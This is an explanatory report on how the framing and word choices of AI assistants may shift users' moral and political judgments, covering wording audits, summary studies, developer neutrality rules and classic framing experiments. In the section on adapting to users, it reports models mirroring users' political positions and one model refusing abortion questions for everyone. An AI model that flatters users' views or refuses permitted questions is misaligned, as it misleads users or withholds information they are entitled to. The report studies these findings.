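# How the word choices of AI assistants shift users' moral and political judgments

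## What framing is and how its effects are measured

Framing is the choice of how to describe a matter, including which words to use, which figures to give and which side to put first. A framing effect is a change in people's judgment caused by that choice. Social scientists have studied these effects since the 1950s, mostly in news reports, political speeches and survey questions.

An AI assistant that writes "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture", or "undocumented" instead of "illegal", has stated nothing false. But if assistants regularly choose the milder of the available words, they might still change what users think of the things those words name. Much of the evidence on whether this happens, and by how much, predates AI assistants.

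In *The Psychology of Framing*, a long review, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concede that "frame" has no single good definition. Some scholars use it for a structure in the mind and others for a feature of a message. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls these "frames in thought" and "frames in communication". A framing effect occurs when how a speaker puts something shapes how a listener thinks about it.

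### Equivalence framing, issue framing and loaded terms

Equivalence framing means describing the same facts in different but logically equivalent ways. For example, if a bill would give legal status to 70% of the migrants in a country who lack it, a newspaper could report that 70% would gain legal status or that 30% would not. In the best-known experiment, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose differently between disease programmes depending on whether the results were described as lives saved or lives lost. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, also counts changes of unit as equivalence framing, such as giving a rate per day instead of per year.

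Issue framing, or emphasis framing, stresses one consideration over another. A speaker can introduce an immigration bill by talking about either pressure on public services or migrants' contribution to economic growth. Both effects may be real, and neither implies the other. Brugman and a colleague reviewed political framing experiments and found that about nine in ten of the frames were of this kind. An average across "framing studies" therefore mostly reflects changes in emphasis and is weak evidence about the effect of swapping a single word.

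A loaded term names a thing and also conveys a judgment of it. A euphemism is milder than the plain term for the same thing, and a dysphemism is harsher.

| Change | One version | Another version | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence framing | "70% would gain legal status" | "30% would not gain legal status" | Which side of one figure appears |
| Loaded term | "illegal immigrants" | "undocumented immigrants" | The characterisation of the same people |
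| Issue framing | Pressure on public services | Contribution to economic growth | The consideration that gets attention |
| Argument | "The bill would raise tax receipts" | "The bill would encourage more illegal entry" | The claim, which a reader can dispute |

Researchers disagree about where loaded terms belong. Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013), in *“Illegal,” “Undocumented,” or “Unauthorized”*, treat the three labels in their title as equivalence frames, because all three refer to immigrants without legal status. Druckman sets a stricter condition. Two survey wordings count as equivalent only if someone can clearly establish that they are logically the same and do not amount to different questions. "Forbid" and "not allow" plausibly pass. (In the mid-1970s 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it.)

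The labels "illegal" and "undocumented" for migrants are not logically equivalent. Demographers quoted by Merolla and colleagues point out that many of these migrants do have documents, usually counterfeit ones, and that "illegal" also fits badly because American law expressly permitted employers to hire them until 1986. So a person can agree that someone lacks legal status and still reject either label, whereas anyone who accepts the 70% figure must also accept the 30% figure. Each label also implies more than a lack of legal status. "Illegal" emphasizes a broken law and, its critics say, attaches the offence to the whole person. "Undocumented" suggests a matter of paperwork, and the *Washington Times* objected that it removes a stigma that ought to stay.

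Loaded terms therefore fall between equivalence frames and issue frames. They can refer to the same people, as equivalence frames keep the same facts, but they also bring in a consideration, as issue frames do. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which tested how the wording of a question changes the answers of ten language models, takes this view. The study switched between "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" while keeping the policy question fixed. It warns that such labels may carry their own presuppositions, and it counts these as part of what is being tested.

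How a framing is classified affects what a shift in opinion means. If two sentences are equivalent, a reader who answers them differently is reacting to the wording rather than the facts. Druckman treats this as failing a basic requirement for competent citizens, that their preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of a description. A reader who reacts to a loaded term, however, may be reacting to a difference in content. Even equivalent sentences can differ slightly in what they convey, because, as Brugman notes, a speaker who reports that two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third do not, hints at their own view.

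Experiments often mix these kinds of framing. To test issue frames on legalisation, Merolla and colleagues asked half their respondents whether immigrants should get "amnesty" and the other half whether they should get "the opportunity to eventually become legal citizens". But "amnesty" is a loaded term, and it arguably names a different policy with fewer conditions. A difference in the two groups' answers could therefore come from the word, the emphasis or the policy.

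### The baseline problem

The measured effect of a milder word depends on which word it is compared with. Suppose people rate how wrong a practice is on a seven-point scale, and their ratings average 6.0 when they read a harsh name for it, 5.4 with a plain name and 5.0 with a euphemism. A researcher who compares the euphemism with the harsh name would correctly find an effect of 1.0 point, and one who compares it with the plain name would correctly find an effect of 0.4.

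Published studies differ in this way. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues replaced disagreeable terms with agreeable ones, such as "torture" with "enhanced interrogation", so they measured the gap between the two ends of the range. *Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* compared people's judgments of bribery and fraud when the acts were described with euphemisms and with their non-euphemistic counterparts. Averaging effect sizes from the two designs requires an adjustment. It is also not always obvious which design a study has used, since many people would consider "torture" the plain word rather than a disagreeable one.

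Experiments with more than two labels show clearly that the measured effect depends on which labels are compared. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans rated their feelings towards people living in the country without authorisation, who were described by one of five labels. "Illegal aliens", "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented aliens" all drew colder ratings than "undocumented immigrants" and "noncitizens". The adjective appears to affect the ratings when "undocumented immigrants" is compared with "illegal immigrants", but the noun appears to affect them when the comparison is with "undocumented aliens".

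Removing an adjective to measure its effect can also change which people the term describes. In *What Americans think about immigrants depends on how you ask*, the polling company YouGov randomly gave people one of three terms: 22% had an unfavourable opinion of "immigrants", 38% of "illegal immigrants" and 39% of "undocumented immigrants". Much of the 16- or 17-point gap may reflect opinions about different people, because "immigrants" includes naturalised citizens and visa holders. Unfavourable views of the two labels that name the same group differed by one point, far inside the margin of error.

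A study that compares two opposing framings without a neutral one can also miss that one framing has a larger effect than the other. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested language models with neutrally worded survey questions as a baseline. Averaged over their changes of terminology and premise, wording from the "pro" side of an issue moved the models' answers by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and wording from the "anti" side moved them by only 0.23 points the other way. These results don't show how human readers would respond, but the effect on people could be uneven too.

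The most useful baseline for measuring an AI assistant's framing effects is what the user would have read otherwise. Merolla and colleagues counted labels in American newspapers and cable news from 2007 to 2011. Of the stories that dealt with people without legal status, 96% used "illegal". "Unauthorized", which many demographers prefer as the plainer term, appeared 21 times in nearly 5,500 articles. For that audience, an assistant that wrote "undocumented" would have replaced the harsh word "illegal", and hardly ever "unauthorized". The baseline has since shifted because newsrooms changed their vocabulary. The Associated Press, for example, stopped calling people "illegal" in 2013.

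### Units of measurement

The simplest measure of a framing effect is how many points the average answer moves on a rating scale. Merolla and colleagues scored answers from −2 (strongly restrictive) to +2 (strongly permissive). Replacing "amnesty" with the "opportunity" wording moved the average by about 0.7 points, or 17% of the range. The percentage is easy to misread as the share of people who changed sides.

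Effects in percentage points measure differences in the share of people who give a particular answer. In the same survey, some respondents read that the immigrants in question "came to the U.S. as young children". Republicans who read this were 13.4 percentage points less likely to take the most restrictive position than Republicans who did not.

Neither unit is easy to compare between studies, since one study may use a five-point scale and another a 100-point thermometer. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers, which measures how widely the answers spread around their average. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Reviewers use these labels to summarize findings. For example, Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments and described the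 effects of framing on political attitudes and emotions as medium-sized.

Other studies report the correlation r, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two things vary together, here the wording and the answer. With two groups of equal size the conversion is

r = d / √(d² + 4)

For a d of 0.2, that gives an r of 0.2 / √4.04, or about 0.1. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in answers that is associated with the wording, which is about 1%.

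Multiplying d by the scale's standard deviation converts it back to points. A d of 0.2 is 0.2 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and 0.28 points on one with a standard deviation of 1.4. Dividing a difference in points by the standard deviation gives d. If 1.4 is about right for opinions as divided as those on legalisation, the 0.7-point "amnesty" difference is a d of roughly 0.5.

Converting an effect size (d) into percentage points requires an assumption about how attitudes are distributed. If they follow a bell curve and half the public supports a policy, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises support from 50% to about 58%. If only 10% support it, the same shift raises support to about 14%. A small d can therefore matter much more in a close vote than in a lopsided one. The effect on individuals is still slight. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one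 who read the favourable wording will hold the more favourable view about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

### Reading an experiment

Most of these numbers come from experiments that randomly assign each participant to read one of the wordings. The groups then differ, on average, only in the wording they read, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce is an effect of the wording.

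Preregistration means researchers record their predictions and planned analysis before they collect data, so they cannot later pick whichever comparison came out well. It also makes failed predictions visible. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had predicted larger effects when models answer in free text than when they choose from fixed options, but for changes of terminology, nine of the ten models showed larger effects with fixed options.

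Researchers submit, and journals accept, striking results more readily than null ones. This publication bias makes the average published effect too large. *Null Effects of Framing Welcoming Ordinances* (Doherty, Garbarski and Guzman Rivera, 2023) is an exception that reports a null result. The researchers varied the stated purpose of local measures to welcome immigrants, using frames that looked strong, and found no effect on residents of Cook County, Illinois, either overall or in any subgroup examined.

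Coppock (2019) checked a published framing effect by repeating the experiment, which presented concealed-handgun laws as a matter of either citizens' rights or public safety. The difference between the two framings was 0.33 standard units in the original study of 518 people and 0.21 in the repeat with 1,009. The effect was real and perhaps smaller than first reported, although samples of this size could produce such a drop by chance.

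### From an assistant's wording to public judgment

The prediction that assistants will soften the public's moral and political judgments holds only if assistants choose milder words than their users would otherwise meet, those words change users' judgments, and the change lasts or builds up over repeated exposure.

Different kinds of study test each link. A wording audit measures which words a model chooses but doesn't involve readers. An experiment on readers can show that a word shifts judgments, but researchers usually ask for the judgment right after the reading. Measuring persistence, the share of an effect that remains later, takes a follow-up study. The audit and the experiment must also use the same baseline. If an audit finds that assistants avoid the harshest word, researchers can't take the size of the effect from an experiment that used the plain word as its baseline.

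To illustrate how the links combine, suppose, with invented numbers, that a milder word shifts judgment by a d of 0.2, an assistant's habits change the word a user reads in half of the relevant answers, and a quarter of the effect survives a week. The average shift from one relevant answer after a week is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.025, which is too small for most experiments to detect. But a regular user may read hundreds of such answers. The total could exceed the original 0.2 if each answer adds to the effect of the last, but not if each only renews a fading effect.

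## Which words AI assistants choose

Researchers could test directly whether assistants tend to use milder words by asking them thousands of ordinary questions about interrogation, migration or war and counting how often each competing term appears in the answers. Most published audits instead measure related properties, such as how a model paraphrases insults, whether a summary has the same tone as its source, or which side of a political issue a text supports.

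### Rewriting a user's text

The best evidence of softening comes from paraphrases of offensive sentences. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 599 sensitive expressions from slang dictionaries and similar sources, emphasizing misogynistic terms and slurs against Black, gay and transgender people. They took up to 45 sentences per expression from a large collection of web pages, 23,347 in total, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each one three times. The prompt gave no guidance on tone. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 attempts, about one in 300.

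Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of 1,250 originals, each alongside one of its paraphrases, without knowing which was which. The scale had four levels: formal or polite (1), informal (2), derogatory (3) and taboo (4). On average, paraphrasing lowered derogatory sentences by 0.87 levels and taboo sentences by 1.7, which put the taboo ones between informal and derogatory. One original greeted its reader with a homophobic slur, and two of its three paraphrases used "individual" instead.

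Some of this drop is probably a statistical artefact. Raters are inconsistent, so a sentence that reached the top level partly because its rater was strict will tend to score lower on a second reading, even if its wording is unchanged. Consistent with this, polite sentences, which could only move up, rose slightly, by 0.16 levels. But the artefact doesn't easily explain why informal sentences fell by 0.38 levels, since they had two levels above them and only one below. A fall of 1.7 levels is also hard to attribute to inconsistent raters.

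Ferrara and colleagues showed that a small model from 2024 cleans up offensive language even when nobody asks it to. However, this doesn't mean the model would also change "illegal immigrants" to "undocumented immigrants". A developer has obvious reasons to stop a model from repeating a slur, but much less reason to stop it from using policy terms such as "torture", which appears in treaties and newspapers.

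AI models can make argumentative writing more emotional when they edit it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 that argued for or against self-driving cars. Each student had revised a first draft after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and counted emotional words using a standard list. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of such words by less than 5%, while the models used 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones.

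If the models generally preferred milder words, negative words should have become rarer, but both positive and negative words increased. Part of the increase may come from the models' style. They also added many adjectives and cut 40 to 60% of the pronouns, and text edited this way will match more entries in almost any list of emotional words. Positive words did increase more than negative ones, though, and some edits are clearly softer. One student's essay mentioned "the death of an Arizona woman at the hands of a self-driving Uber". GPT-5 mini changed this to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". In the same paragraph, it replaced the student's list of objections to self-driving cars with a remark that the technology is imperfect. A count of emotional words doesn't distinguish the first edit, which changes the wording, from the second, which changes the argument.

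Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly selected 55 of them to have access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among participants who had the model write much of their text than in the group without access. This comparison is not randomised, because participants chose how much to use the model, and 28 of the 55 used it lightly or not at all. People who hand most of an essay to a model may have had no firm opinion to begin with and might have written a neutral essay anyway. Comparing all 55 with the other 45 would avoid this problem. Even a randomised result would be about stance rather than vocabulary, since a neutral essay can contain plenty of harsh words.

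### Summaries

The source text is a natural baseline for judging a summary, because the user would otherwise have read it. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had four small or older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. They used another model to classify each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's category differed from the source's in about 22% of cases.

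In the news interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, in 9 to 13% of summaries depending on the model. Changes from neutral to negative were nearly as common, at 7 to 9%. Overall, summaries that became more favourable outnumbered those that became less favourable by only 1 to 7 percentage points. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. For three of the four models, almost as many summaries changed in one direction as in the other, while the fourth, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, made reviews less favourable overall.

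Praise lost force as well as criticism, so this looks more like a general flattening of tone than a softening of criticism. The difference hardly matters for a subject like war or torture, where there is little praise to flatten. Some of the changes will also be classification errors, especially in texts on the border between two categories.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found contrary evidence. The study examined 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 systems, none newer than 2024. It counted a summary as "framed" if the summary presented the event through an identifiable interpretation, for example with evaluative wording or by assigning blame. Three GPT models labelled the summaries, and the researchers corrected the totals using expert labels on a sample of 320. About 53% of human-written summaries were framed for political news, and 31% for health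 and science. The larger models often exceeded both figures.

In one example from the study, a model's summary was harsher than a human's. The human-written summary reported that burgers and sausages in South Africa contained "donkey, water buffalo and goat meat", while the model's summary described the country as "hit by a growing scandal". But Pastorino and Moosavi recorded only whether a summary was framed, not in which direction, so their rates can't show whether dramatic examples like this one are more common than mild ones.

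### Political terms

The audit that comes closest to the vocabulary of policy debates compares models with politicians. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, drew up two lists of 1,000 two-word phrases, one of phrases that Democrats in the US Congress use much more than Republicans, and one of the reverse. "Gun violence" and "minimum wage" are Democratic phrases by this measure, and "illegal immigrants" and "job creators" are Republican ones. Rozado then had 20 conversational models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and compared how often these phrases appeared. The score is

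score = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of word frequencies differ and is zero if they are identical. A negative score means that the model's phrasing is closer to that of the Democrats.

All 20 models had negative scores. The method also seems to work on human writing. Across 48 news outlets, the balance of partisan phrases correlated at 0.80 with independent ratings of each outlet's slant. Rozado notes that the models' scores may not reflect political bias, since phrases like "gun violence" and "unemployment benefits" may simply be more common in everyday English than "balanced budget" or "fiscal year".

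The lists also mix labels with topics, which is a bigger problem for judging whether the models prefer mild wording. "Illegal immigrants" is a label that a writer could replace with another, while "minimum wage" is mostly a topic. A model that often brings up the minimum wage will look more Democratic because of its emphasis, whatever labels it uses. The Democratic phrase also isn't always the milder one. "Gun violence" is not gentle, and the Republican phrase "job creators" is a flattering name for employers. So the scores are decent evidence that the models of 2024 sounded more like Democrats than Republicans, but only indirect evidence that they preferred euphemisms.

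Newer models differ in how readily they take sides. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models writing tasks in Swedish before Sweden's election in September 2026. The tasks covered 107 policy proposals and 77 kinds of text, such as speeches and opinion pieces. Each request had a neutral version, one in favour and one against, which made 148,302 requests across the six models. When the request was neutral, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok did so on only 9, and on 50 it mostly wrote texts that gave only the case in favour. On a proposal to require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored 1.2 on a scale from −2 to +2, while the other five models averaged about zero.

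These figures rely on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the texts, and the researchers had not finished checking its labels against human ones. Some of the "neutral" requests also favored one side, such as one for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. This may help explain why no model wrote mostly against any proposal.

Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, said in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that most of the companies seem to aim for "fairly neutral and inoffensive texts". That is plausible, but the study measured only the stance of each text, and even a perfectly balanced article about migrants has to choose a term for them.

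### One vocabulary, or the user's own?

The audits so far have treated each model's word choices as independent of the user's, but in a conversation the model may adapt to the user's words.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that switching from one side's terms to the other's moved models' answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, toward the side whose terms were used. The shift from neutral questions, a separate result, was also 0.74 points. Among the seven models whose weights are public, changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of comparisons. For the three closed models, the figure was 4.2%, nearly all of it due to GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in about a fifth of its multiple-choice comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in less than 1% of theirs.

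The effect also varied by topic, from 0.28 points for immigration to 1.10 for the war in Gaza. The standard example of loaded terms, "illegal" and "undocumented", comes from immigration, so it may be one of the weaker examples for models.

Loaded terms can influence a model even when the task isn't political. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) asked eight models to translate recipes from various cultures without specifying the target language. The prompt included a word such as "aggressor" or "neighbour", and the models responded differently depending on the word.

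How much a model adapts to its user's views depends on the model and the subject. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT mirrored every user's position on abortion, Grok accommodated only conservatives, and Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never answered anyone else. On settled questions such as climate change, five of the systems gave all users the same position.

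The evidence above concerns the stance of the answers, but a model could move towards a user's position without using the user's words, or repeat the words while disagreeing. The best evidence from real accounts suggests that personalisation works mainly through emphasis. In the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's party. The Princeton researchers attributed this to what the answers emphasised, and found no substantial difference in tone. Their analysis is preliminary, and the effect is small.

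The prediction that AI assistants will soften public judgment depends heavily on whether they echo their users' terms. Suppose that 60% of the people who ask about a migration policy write "illegal immigrants" and 40% write "undocumented immigrants". An assistant that always writes "undocumented" replaces the term for 60% of them, while one that always repeats the user's term replaces it for no one. If an assistant echoes half of its users and writes "undocumented" for the rest, it replaces the term for 30%, which halves any average effect. Echoing could still reinforce what people already think, but that would make opinions more divided rather than milder.

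When paraphrasing, GPT-4o-mini clearly did not echo slurs. Assistants probably replace the most offensive words and often repeat ordinary political labels, but the audits don't show how offensive a word must be before assistants replace it. Researchers could find out fairly easily by asking the same question with each label and counting the labels in the answers. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues could probably do this with the free-text answers they already have.

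### How training could produce mild wording

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. At this stage its word choices reflect those of its sources, including any newsroom that has stopped using a harsh term. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, often written by contractors. Finally, people or other models rate its answers, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rated kinds more likely.

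This last stage can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. In the standard version of the method, training balances the reward for an answer against a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With the best possible balance, the odds of one answer over another are multiplied by

exp(Δr / β)

where Δr is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. Take two answers that differ in a single word, and suppose the original model was equally likely to write either. If raters' slight fondness for polite phrasing gives the milder one 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1, the odds become e², or about 7.4 to 1. The model now writes the milder word 88% of the time. (The numbers are invented, but the mechanism does not need any rater to have thought about politics.)

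There is some evidence that the later stages of training matter. Rozado also tested base models, which have been through only the first stage, and found that their phrasing leaned towards the Democrats too, but much less than the conversational models' phrasing did. This is consistent with the original training text causing a small lean that later training enlarges. But Rozado points out that base models often write incoherently, which would weaken any measured lean.

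Nobody can yet say which stage is responsible. Ferrara and colleagues tested one finished model and had no earlier version to compare it with. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say that finding the cause of the effects they observed would require testing successive versions of the same model during training. Outside researchers mostly don't have access to those versions, which the companies hold.

### What developers ask for, and what they test

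Mild wording may also be partly deliberate, because the companies publish rules on how their models should discuss politics. Anthropic's rule on vocabulary is the most explicit. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists using "neutral terminology over politically-loaded terminology where possible" as a desired behaviour. The company put this list into the instructions that Claude receives at the start of each conversation in Anthropic's own app, though businesses that build on the model can set different instructions.

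If Claude consistently followed a rule to use neutral words, it would replace "illegal aliens" with something milder and "enhanced interrogation" with something blunter. But people disagree about which words are neutral. If half the audience thinks "torture" is the plain name and the other half thinks it is an accusation, a cautious model might avoid both "torture" and "enhanced interrogation" and describe the methods, or it might use a vague phrase like "harsh treatment".

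Character training could add to this. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded its models for certain traits, one of which is answering so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A label that only one side uses would identify the model with that side, so this training should favour labels that neither side objects to, which are often less specific.

Anthropic's broader statement of principles is *Claude's Constitution* (2026). In the passage on politics, which the blogger learntechmaury quotes in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to provide balanced information and generally avoid volunteering political opinions. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data.

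OpenAI's counterpart is the *Model Spec* (2025), an often-revised document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That could cover some loaded terms, since calling a policy an "amnesty" arguably assumes something about it. In October, the company reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, and removed most of its detailed guidance on style, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). With less guidance, the choice between two words presumably depends more on what the model learned in training.

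Both companies also test for political bias, but neither test detects a mild vocabulary well. Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair covers the same topic from opposing political sides, for example by asking for essays defending each party's healthcare policy. A model then grades whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two Claude models scored 94 to 97%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

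Because this method compares a model's answers with each other, it can miss a slanted term that appears in both. If Claude wrote "undocumented immigrants" in both the left-wing and the right-wing essay, the pair would look balanced even though the right-wing essay had used the left's term. Anthropic partly acknowledges this, saying that too simple a comparison would miss subtle bias in word choice and that word choice varies naturally even between balanced answers.

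OpenAI's test focuses more on the user's language. It has about 500 questions, which word each topic in five ways across the political spectrum, including emotionally charged versions, according to Briefly's summary of a press article. The article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, says the test treats three behaviours as problems: presenting political opinions as the model's own, amplifying a user's emotional language and covering a contested topic from one side. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did better than its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

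A model trained to do well on this test should be less likely to repeat a user's charged words. It would reply to both harsh and glowing language in milder terms, which would again flatten the wording, this time on purpose.

Models seem to become vaguer when they are told to be neutral. The political scientist Justin Grimmer, whose team had people judge the slant of models' answers, told Fox Business in *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that models told to be neutral use "more ambivalent-type terms" and that people perceive their answers as more neutral. So a company that relies on users' impressions of bias would have a reason to prefer ambivalent wording, even if other wording would be more informative.

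### When the milder word is more accurate

Harsh words often imply an extra claim, so an assistant's milder words are not necessarily a fault. A slur expresses contempt for a person without giving any information about them. "Murder" implies an intent that may not have been established, which is why careful reporters write "killing" before a conviction. The demographers whom Merolla and colleagues quoted thought "illegal" poorly described many of the people it was applied to. In the South African example, the human summary without the word "scandal" was both milder and more informative, because it named the animals in the burgers.

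On this view, an assistant that replaces a harsh word with a milder one is often correcting a mistake. If readers then judge the matter less severely, their judgment has improved.

Milder words can also leave things out. A reader learns almost nothing from "enhanced interrogation" about what the interrogators did. GPT-5 mini's "fatal Arizona collision" left out the woman who died, although it also left out "at the hands of", which blames the car in a way that a court might not. An assistant could reasonably choose the wording that lets the reader work out more of what happened without asserting anything unproven. That would sometimes be the mild word and sometimes the harsh one, so the assistant would not regularly prefer either.

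Another reply, less obvious but seemingly stronger, is that accuracy can justify particular words but doesn't justify always favouring the same kind of word when either would be acceptable. A fair-minded editor could often accept either of two words. In 100 such cases, an assistant with no lean would choose the milder word about half the time. One that chose it 90 times would have a clear lean, even though no single choice was a mistake.

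To separate these possibilities, an audit would need to rate each word's accuracy as well as its harshness. The experts in Ferrara and colleagues' study rated only how sensitive each sentence was, so a paraphrase that removed an insult and one that removed a fact could get the same score.

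## Experiments with logically equivalent wordings

The main difficulty with loaded terms is that readers may be responding to a difference in content. Logically equivalent wordings seem to avoid this problem, so for decades psychologists treated experiments with them as proof that wording alone can change a judgment.

### The disease problem

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman gave short questionnaires to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia. The students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and chose between two programmes for fighting it. One group of 152 read the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 read them described as deaths.

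| Wording | Certain programme | Chose it | Gamble | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do | 78% |

The certain programme and the gamble each have the same result in both rows, but support for the certain programme was 50 percentage points lower when the students read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

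They explained it with prospect theory, which they had published two years earlier. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, and each further life gained or lost matters a little less than the one before. In a 1992 version of the theory, a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. If we leave out the theory's adjustment of probabilities, the four options have these values:

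- 200 saved for certain: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- a one-third chance of 600 saved: 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93
- 400 deaths for certain: −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439
- a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths: −2.25 × 2/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ −418

People prefer the certain programme when their starting point is that everyone dies, and the gamble when it is that everyone lives. The word "saved" suggests the first starting point, and "die" suggests the second.

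This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect depends on leaving out part of the certain programme's outcome. The usual wording mentions only the 200 survivors or only the 400 deaths, while the gamble's description covers both possibilities. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) describes an experiment by Druckman in which the certain programme read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the effect disappeared. In Kühberger's own experiments, cutting half of the gamble's description also removed the effect, and other additions and cuts could reverse it.

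An assistant could use this remedy whenever it reports a figure, for example by writing that a bill would give legal status to 70% of the migrants who lack it but not to the other 30%. Loaded terms are harder to fix this way, because a term like "enhanced interrogation" has no missing half to add.

### How large the effect is

The original result was unusually large, but the effect is among the most reliable in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) reported on the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 experiments with 36 groups of participants, 6,344 people in total. The disease problem produced an effect size of d = 0.60. Publication bias can't explain this figure, since the project included every group's results.

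A later survey gave the problem to over 100,000 people in 49 countries and found an effect of 0.61 in Cohen's h, which measures differences between percentages and is similar in size to d. The original difference between 72% and 22% is about 1.05 on this measure, while 0.61 is closer to a difference between 65% and 35%.

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give somewhat smaller averages. In 1998, Kühberger pooled results from about 30,000 participants and found an average effect (d) of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended that analysis in 2018 and found 0.52 after correcting for publication bias. Effects ranged from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the design. In studies close to the original problem, 63% of people chose the certain programme when they read about gains and 41% when they read about losses, a gap of 22 points. A more recent project varied the numbers, probabilities,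 layout and stakes (human lives, animals, crops or money) and found an average gap of about 26 points.

So a fair estimate is about half of the famous 50 points, which would still be enough to reverse a majority.

### Which kind of framing resembles an assistant's choice

In the disease problem, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. An assistant's description of a migration policy or an interrogation does not involve such a choice. In 1998, the psychologists Irwin Levin, Sandra Schneider and Gary Gaeth distinguished experiments like the disease problem, which they called risky-choice framing, from two other kinds.

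Attribute framing describes a single property in positive or negative terms. Ground beef can be "75% lean" or "25% fat", and a treatment can have an 80% survival rate or a 20% mortality rate. Goal framing presents either the benefits of doing something or the harms of not doing it. For example, the writer of a health leaflet can promise that screening will catch cancers early or warn that skipping it will let them grow.

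Attribute framing, which describes the same thing more or less favourably, comes closest to an assistant's choice between two descriptions. The resemblance is imperfect because loaded terms aren't logically equivalent. Goal framing is closer to what an assistant does when it urges a user to act, but it has little effect on persuasion. Kühberger reports effects of about 0.10.

Studies of attribute framing mostly find an effect, but there is less evidence than for the disease problem. Kühberger knew of only one meta-analysis, which pooled 25 studies of how consumers respond to descriptions of food. The average effect size (d) was 0.47, combining a large effect on attitudes (0.82) with almost none on intentions (0.05). Applying this pattern to politics would be a large extrapolation, but if it holds there, a favourable description might make people think better of a policy without making them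 much more likely to vote or campaign for it.

Direct experience also weakens attribute framing. When people can taste the beef, the label matters less or not at all. Few users have direct experience of an interrogation or a drone strike, so they would have little to check an assistant's description against.

### Wording in moral dilemmas

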